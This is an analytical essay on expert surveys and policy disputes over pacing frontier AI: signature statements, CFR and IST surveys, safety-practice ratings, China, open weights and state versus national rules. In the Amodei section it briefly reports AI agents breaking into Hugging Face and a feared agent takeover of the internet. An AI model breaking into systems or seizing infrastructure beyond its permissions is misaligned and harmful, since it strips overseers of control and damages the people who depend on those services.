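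A list of signatures doesn't show why other people didn't sign. Some disagree with the statement, but others never see it, dislike one phrase or worry about their employer's reaction. When senior managers sign first, their staff may also feel more comfortable signing, or less comfortable refusing.

The number of signatures also depends on the date of the count. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the total for *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the statement came out. The total soon rose to 1,171 and later to 1,386. That growth doesn't show that opinion inside the companies was changing, since many people may have heard about the statement only after its release.

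These totals also don't show how common the view is, because that depends on how many people were eligible to sign. The 1,171 signatures would be 23% of 5,000 eligible people but 4% of 30,000. Some signatories are executives responsible for strategy and public benefit, not researchers. The 65,000 signatures on the superintelligence statement are even weaker evidence of expert opinion because members of the public could sign.

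Signatures are good evidence that particular people hold a view, if the organisers check them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the center's staff verified signatories by email or personal contact. When the chief scientists of rival companies sign the same request, it shows that some insiders are worried too. But finding out whether most of their colleagues agree requires a survey of a representative sample.

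### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed experts about AI and world politics between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. CFR recruited respondents by emailing its own members and an international network of foreign-policy institutes. Among those who described themselves, only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research, while 84% lived in North America and 41% were at least 65. The results are therefore better evidence of the views of the American foreign-policy establishment than of those of AI researchers.

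Respondents agreed most about governance. More than 80% expected international AI rules in 2035 to be closer to complete fragmentation, where each major country runs its own system, than to a common set of enforced rules. Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as courts and regulators, to keep pace with AI.

CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how well institutions would have kept pace by 2035, so the answers are forecasts. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, conclude from them that experts agree governance "is failing", but a respondent could think that governments are coping reasonably well today and will fall behind later.

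The takeaways also overstate a result about accidents, reporting that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. CFR asked respondents how much each of seven possible events would shift their estimates if it happened. More than 70% thought an accident would make governance more coherent, but they did not have to choose the event most likely to bring about change. Respondents most often expected any binding international agreement to come from a deal between the United States and China.

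Respondents were split over how many organisations or states will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, with 46% expecting only a few and 54% expecting dozens. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale, so an average would describe very few of them. Age explains some of the split. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected only a few, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or older.

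This disagreement matters for regulation. If only two or three organisations can build such systems, a few governments could restrict them by agreement, but if dozens can, many more countries would have to take part. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents differ over whether progress will keep depending on ever more computing power or new methods will make advanced AI cheap.

CFR did not ask respondents which rules they wanted. Respondents who expect fragmented rules may regret the fragmentation, or may prefer each country to set its own rules.

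For *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another American think tank, asked a question closer to policy. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. The result suggests that many people in national security have doubts about racing ahead, but it doesn't show what they would do instead. Someone who thinks the risk is too high might want stricter testing, an agreement with China or a complete halt. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, which its lead author thinks would have changed the results.

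### Do most AI researchers want a slowdown?

In November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This would be a striking change from 2024, when O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 40% of researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, 29% supported it and the rest took neither side, according to Tech Brew (2025).

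These figures measure different things. A researcher can oppose the fastest possible development and still be happy with the current pace, so the 40% in 2024 is not the share who wanted a slowdown. The 2026 figure combines people who would slow the work with people who would stop it. A researcher who wants two extra months of testing before each release could count towards the same majority as one who wants companies to shut down their largest projects.

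Sandle's summary of the survey doesn't give its sample size, exact question or response rate. If already alarmed researchers were the most likely to reply, the true share could be well below half. But the result fits with other signs of growing concern, including *Pacing the Frontier* and the resignations and warnings of September. It suggests that opinion has moved, but is too imprecise to show by how much.

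### Fifty safety practices

Experts agree more about precautions that would let development continue. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 specialists in AI safety and governance a few weeks after the pause letter. It asked them to rate 50 practices that companies trying to build AGI might adopt, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Fifty-one replied, about half of them from such companies.

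On average, 85% of respondents supported each practice, and fewer than 5% opposed it. Support reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning independent audits of models, restricting unsafe uses and "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Reporting safety incidents was also popular, with an average score of 1.7.

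Respondents strongly supported pausing development if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which was the most surprising result given the argument over the pause letter. The average score was 1.6 (1.4 among company staff and 1.9 among everyone else). Many people who would not stop work immediately may therefore accept a rule to stop it later under agreed conditions. They could still disagree about which capabilities should trigger the pause and who should decide.

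Practices that involved telling others about a new model, or giving them access to it, divided respondents more:

| Practice | All | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify a government before releasing a powerful model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify people it would affect | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
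| Let other AI companies scrutinise their work | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify other AI companies before releasing it | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Company staff were the most supportive group across all 50 practices, but the least supportive of notifying a government. With only 25 company staff, 13 academics and 13 people from civil society, none of the differences between groups on individual practices was statistically significant. The pattern suggests that company staff may favour strict precautions more when those precautions leave their employers in charge, which is worth testing in a larger survey.

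About 42% of respondents supported notifying other AI companies, the only practice without majority support. Most of the rest were unsure or neutral, and only 13% opposed it. Respondents may have doubted that competitors would warn each other. The practice with the most opposition, at 16%, was avoiding sudden jumps in capability, meaning not releasing a model much more capable than any existing one.

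This agreement may have explanations other than real consensus. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording increased agreement. Two people can both support an "independent audit" even if one imagines a week of testing a finished product and the other imagines inspectors working inside the company for months. The researchers also chose whom to invite and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. Nearly all of those invited already worked on AI safety or governance, so the 98% doesn't measure support for audits among AI researchers in general.

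However, support for outside scrutiny extends beyond that community. It was one of the few policies that *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* endorsed in their joint text.

### From broad to contested support

The ranking below combines surveys that asked different groups different questions, so the order is approximate. Percentages are the share who agreed, and scores are averages on the scale from −2 to +2.

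| Measure | Group asked | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and independent audits before release | 51 AI safety and governance specialists, 2023 | 98% |
| Reporting safety incidents | The same 51 specialists | 1.7 |
| Pausing development if tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | The same 51 specialists | 1.6 |
| Holding people who create AI responsible for its real-world impacts | 4,260 AI researchers, 2024 | About 67% |
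| Registering large training runs with a government | The 51 specialists | 1.1 |
| Notifying a government before releasing a powerful model | The 51 specialists | 0.9 |
| Making international treaties and organisations mainly responsible for managing AI risks | 120 machine-learning authors, 2023 | More than half |
| Slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development | AI researchers, 2026 | More than half |
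| Requiring creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work | Academic and industry researchers, 2024 | 47% and 43% |
| Notifying other AI companies before releasing a powerful model | The 51 specialists | About 42% |

Specialists thought companies should adopt the measures at the top of the table, but that doesn't mean they want laws to require them. A specialist might support audits but expect a legal requirement to be slow, expensive or easy to satisfy on paper. Pew found that most AI experts worried more about weak regulation than strict regulation. This suggests that many would accept some legal requirements, but it doesn't show which ones.

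There seems to be no more recent survey of AI experts with separate questions on mandatory audits, incident reporting, liability and licensing. The closest result on liability is that two-thirds of researchers would hold creators responsible, but they could still disagree about whether a developer should pay when a customer misuses its model. Registering a training run is a much weaker requirement than licensing, because the company only has to inform the government rather than wait for its permission.

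## Which disputes over regulation would remain if the facts were settled?

If AI experts agreed on every fact and forecast, they would still disagree about how much risk to accept, who should bear the burden of reducing it and who has the right to decide. But they would probably argue about fewer rules. Some opponents of slowing AI development doubt that it would make AI safer or that China would take part, and evidence could change their minds on either point.

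### When a safety measure is worth its cost

A simple rule is that a measure is worth taking if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the loss it causes. Suppose a delay would cut the probability of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The delay would then prevent an expected loss of 10 units (0.01 × 1,000). Someone who thinks the delay itself would cause a loss of 5 units should support it, and someone who thinks it would cause a loss of 20 should oppose it, even though their forecasts of disaster match. They might disagree about the loss from delay because one expects AI to cure more diseases, which is a difference in forecasts, or because one thinks it is worse to make sick people wait, which is a difference in values.

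People with very different forecasts can still agree on a cheap measure, such as a safety test that costs 0.1 units. A worried researcher who puts the risk at 20% might expect the test to cut it by one percentage point, a benefit of 10 units. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.5% might expect a cut of only 0.02 points, a benefit of 0.2 units. Both should support the test, although one estimate of the risk is 40 times the other. They would disagree about the delay, because even a delay that removed the whole risk would be worth only 5 units to the sceptic. This may be why far more experts support testing and audits than a slowdown.

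The case for a measure depends on how much it would lower the risk, not on how large the risk is. Someone with a p(doom) of 50% has little reason to support a delay if they think it would only postpone the disaster.

### How much risk national security practitioners would accept

In an Institute for Security and Technology (IST) survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 American national security practitioners how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Of the respondents, 26% put the chance at 10% or more. The researchers also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

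| Highest acceptable risk | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| From 1% to just under 5% | About 15% |
| 5% or more | 26%, including 12% who would accept 20% or more |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

The 15% is the share left over from the published figures, so it is approximate.

The 61% mentioned earlier, who put the risk at or above their own limit, are about 34 of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, out of 111 respondents. Of those 56, 45% gave an estimate in a higher range than their limit, and 16% gave an estimate and a limit in the same range. Someone in the second group could have expected a 2% risk and been willing to accept 4%. The foreword's statement that "a majority of respondents" put the risk at or above their limit therefore goes further than the data.

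The sample also limits the result. IST invited 350 people through professional contacts and referrals, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people who were already interested in AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute funded and partnered in the survey. It campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and evidence that officials are worried would help its case. That is a reason to repeat the survey with a different sponsor, though it doesn't make the answers false.

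The limits people gave depend on the benefits they expect from American leadership in AI as well as on their values, so two people with identical values could choose different limits. If leadership would bring 50 units of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, the break-even risk is 5%. If leadership would bring only 10 units, the break-even risk is 1%.

### What the rule leaves out

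The rule only adds up gains and losses, so it would allow any action with a large enough benefit. But many people think some actions are wrong whatever the benefit. Respondents to the IST survey disagreed widely about acceptable risk, yet 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Smaller majorities wanted to ban AI from using lethal force without human authorisation (56%) and to ban its use in mass surveillance (52%). Some of this support may depend on facts, since several respondents considered current AI unreliable, and better systems might change their minds.

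The rule also doesn't account for who loses and who gains. A delay with a net loss of 5 units might mean that patients lose 4 and companies lose 4, while workers, whose jobs last longer, gain 3. Someone could accept the total and still think the delay is unfair to patients.

The rule also leaves open who may apply it. A company that calculated the risk correctly would still be imposing it on people who never consented to it.

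### Facts, values and interests in three disputes

Three current disputes combine questions of fact with questions of value, and in each of them some participants stand to gain or lose.

| Dispute | Facts and forecasts | Values | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing the most advanced AI | Would extra time make AI safer? Would China catch up? | How much risk is worth taking for earlier benefits or national power? | Leading companies might keep their lead, while chip makers might sell fewer chips |
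| Releasing model weights openly | How much would a release add to what attackers can already do? | How much danger should society accept for the freedom to use and study AI? | Free models take customers from companies that sell access |
| National or state rules | Do different state laws mainly raise costs or show which rules work? | Should a state's voters be able to demand more protection than the national law provides? | Companies save money with one set of rules, especially a weak one |

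### Amodei's proposal for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. In January he already considered AI an existential risk but thought slowing it was impossible, because authoritarian countries would carry on developing it, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

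Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay proposes three steps:

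- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety promises and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that the other side complies.

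Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require those rivals to take it too. The proposal would not stop companies from training new models. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

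Amodei's argument depends mostly on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. In the September essay, he dismisses the 2023 proposal for a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models are far better for research, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Some people who are more worried doubt this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who thinks alignment may take decades would expect little from an extra year.

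### Would China slow down too?

The most common objection to an American slowdown in AI development is that China would carry on. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of losing control of AI by one percentage point, a benefit of 10 units, but raise the chance of China gaining a decisive lead by two percentage points. Someone who puts the loss from a Chinese lead at 800 units would calculate an expected loss of 16 units and oppose the slowdown, while someone who puts it at 200 would calculate an expected loss of 4 and support it. Evidence could help settle how much a slowdown would raise the chance of a Chinese lead, and perhaps what China would do with that lead, but not how much anyone should value American power for its own sake.

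*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind China, even though its lead in research is only a few months, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. Under Parrack's version of a slowdown, companies would limit the computing power they use for research but continue to sell and use AI. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival, which Parrack estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast, so it could give up some speed and still keep up.

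Parrack also points out that haste has drawbacks. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lead is also worth little if China can steal a model overnight, so a slowdown could help the United States by giving companies time to improve their security.

Parrack's analysis is a good answer to people who assume that any slowdown would hand the lead to China, but it depends on uncertain estimates. Parrack considers what would happen if China combined its companies' computing power and the United States could not, or if American export controls failed. Parrack also assumes that slowing down would improve safety, so the analysis can't persuade anyone who doubts that.

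Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country might lead in one capability for a few months without gaining military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, allies and other factors.

### How China responded

Chinese officials and state media objected less to slowing AI than to the terms Amodei proposed. Besides calling for a slowdown, he had asked the American government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI, The Straits Times reported in *China’s Global Times blasts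 Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026).

The criticism has some basis, because Amodei openly wants the United States to stay ahead. But he could sincerely fear both uncontrolled AI and a Chinese lead, so that goal doesn't make his safety argument a pretext.

*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" but also said that all parties should work together on AI. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". By November the White House had nevertheless taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments can both want a hotline without agreeing on who should lead, because it requires very little of either country.

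Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries. A Chinese official could accept all of Amodei's forecasts about dangerous AI and still reject his terms. More research on AI safety would not resolve that dispute, which is about how to divide power between countries.

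### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules that protect their position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted such accusations in June, when Amodei proposed mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. The proposals would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, and Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they hinder it.

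Karpf's strongest point is his doubt that outside evaluators could stay independent without government backing. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because governments require them to. Evaluators paid well by the companies' funders would depend on the people they were checking, and evaluators who earned a fifth of what the employees beside them earned would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares this arrangement to the one between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company whose books it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

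Some of this criticism is too broad. Karpf accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, but the September essay calls for governments to require evaluators, and the November essay proposes legislation. Anthropic also adopted the first step before its rivals had to, which could put the company at a disadvantage. But a voluntary commitment is easy to withdraw, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety became expensive.

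Opponents of a slowdown have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for advanced AI, urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Since both sides stand to gain, pointing out a speaker's interests can't settle whether a slowdown is wise. Interests matter more when we decide who should write the rules and check that companies follow them.

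Governments may struggle to do this without the companies. Many of IST's respondents thought officials lacked the technical expertise to check what AI companies told them. One warned that this could let companies shape policy for profit at the public's expense. Hiring more technical staff would reduce that danger whichever side is right about the risk.

### Should developers release model weights?

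A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. If a company keeps them private, people can use the model only through the company, which can watch for misuse and cut off access. If the company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run, study and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies.

People who share the same values can disagree about whether to release a model because they expect different harms. Suppose publishing a model would bring 3 units of benefit through research, competition and privacy, and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. If publishing raises the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm is 1 unit and publishing is worthwhile. At 0.5 points, the expected harm is 5 units, which exceeds the benefit.

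The size of that increase depends on what is already available. If attackers can download an equally capable model from another country, one more release adds little danger. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable, and that Xi Jinping has promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI. This weakens the case for restricting American models that are no better than those already published. The case is stronger for restricting the first model with a dangerous new ability, because its release could give attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

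A flaw in an open model can also be hard to correct. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an investigation in which Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, reproduced a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. Developers can fully remove such material only by retraining the model, and people who have already downloaded it can keep using the old version. But open weights also make it easier for outsiders to find such flaws.

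Even if everyone agreed on the added danger, some people would accept more of it than others in exchange for freedom. A researcher might object to needing a company's permission to study a technology that affects everyone, and a possible victim of an attack might reply that the researcher's freedom puts other people at risk. People who fear concentrated power may think that keeping advanced AI inside a few companies is also a serious danger.

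Commercial and national interests complicate the argument. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that Amodei and Huang have been on opposite sides over China and open source all year. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, while Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Governments also have a stake, and one of IST's respondents suggested that the decisive contest might be over which models other countries' governments and companies come to rely on. Open models have an advantage there because other countries can run them themselves.

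### National or state rules?

In the United States, people also disagree about whether Congress should override state AI laws. A national law can set a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. Someone who wants strict rules might welcome a national minimum but oppose a national maximum, so support for "national regulation" doesn't show which rules a person would accept.

A national law could also let the government block dangerous models, a power Amodei called for in June, as Axios reported. Lawmakers would then have to decide what officials must prove before using that power. For example, officials might have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

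Requiring officials to show that harm is "imminent" could prevent them from acting on a risk they consider serious. Suppose they think a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster within two years. If the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the expected harm is 50, enough to justify an expensive delay under a rule that simply compares expected harm with cost. But a judge might not consider a 5% chance over two years "imminent". Someone who trusts regulators less than companies may want a demanding standard because it limits what regulators can do, while someone who trusts companies less may want developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it.

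Evidence could help decide whether states should write their own AI laws. It would favor a single national law if fifty sets of rules cost companies a great deal without preventing harm, and it would favor letting states experiment if they discovered useful rules that Congress later adopted. Evidence is less useful for deciding whether Californians should be able to demand more protection than other Americans want. A catastrophe would cross state borders, so people in each state have a stake in what the others decide.

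Parekh describes the rules now under discussion as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". That would leave states free to require more, but it would not settle how strict the federal minimum should be or who should enforce it. The Congress that sits from January 2027 will face those questions.

People who agree that a rule is needed can still disagree about its form. In the cybersecurity questions of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) survey, 93% of respondents favoured some regulatory standard, according to the online summary of *AI and the Future of National Security*. But 36% wanted a mixture of national and industry rules, 31% wanted separate standards for each industry, and 26% wanted mandatory national requirements for all industries.

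### How values change the answer

People who agree on every forecast can still reach opposite decisions if they give different weight to future people. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000, but a million people would die because new medicines arrived later. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the delay would save an expected 800,000 lives, fewer than the million lost. Equally counting another 80 billion people who might live in the future would raise the expected number saved to 8.8 million. The delay would be worthwhile if each future person counted for more than 2.5% as much as a living one.

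People also disagree about who should have to prove their case when evidence is poor. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This favours speed unless someone can show that it is too dangerous. The 2025 statement on superintelligence instead required agreement on safety first. Two people equally unsure about the danger could choose different approaches, although some of their disagreement might be over which mistake would be easier to correct.

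Governments can sometimes settle disputes over who gains and who loses by compensating the losers. If AI raises total income but some people lose their jobs, governments could tax the gains to support them. In June Amodei announced a policy framework for job displacement that Anthropic planned to back with substantial funding. But compensation works only for losses that money can replace, so it can't make up for extinction.

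Someone who cares deeply about liberty could oppose some regulations and support others. They might oppose a ban on publishing model weights because it restricts what researchers and companies may do, but support a rule against AI-assisted mass surveillance because it protects people from their own government.

Another problem is that the people who would bear the risk have not democratically consented to it. Amodei argues that a slowdown would give society time for public debate. Karpf agrees that society should restrain the race but doesn't think company leaders should design the restraints. In polls, most Americans say AI is advancing too quickly. This supports a slowdown, but it doesn't show which kind people would choose once they knew the drawbacks. American voters also can't consent on behalf of people in other countries, who would share the risk but have no vote.

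### Would better evidence end the conflict?

Amodei's change of position is good evidence that new information can move people on policy. He still wanted democratic countries to lead, but the events of the summer changed his mind about whether to slow down. The study of podcast arguments also supports this, since only 16% of the disagreements about existential risk were about values. But the podcast guests were mostly arguing about how dangerous AI is, and values probably matter more in choosing a policy.

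IST's figures give a rough idea of how much disagreement evidence could resolve. If everyone learned that the probability of catastrophe was 3%, they would still disagree about what to do. The 35% of respondents whose limit was below 1% would consider the risk too high to accept for AI leadership, while the 26% whose limit was 5% or more would accept it. If the probability turned out to be 30%, however, no more than 12% would still accept it, and if it were close to zero, most objections would presumably disappear.

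This assumes that people would keep the same limits, and almost a quarter of respondents gave none. Still, it suggests that both simple accounts of the conflict are wrong. Evidence that the risk is very high or very low could end much of the conflict, which would be unlikely if the conflict were mainly moral. If the risk fell in between, people would still have to negotiate or vote on how much to accept.

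Even people who agreed on both facts and values might not act together. The heads of two companies might both think that racing to build more powerful AI is too dangerous, yet each fear losing customers and staff by slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this problem. More safety research or a better moral argument would not remove the incentive to keep racing.
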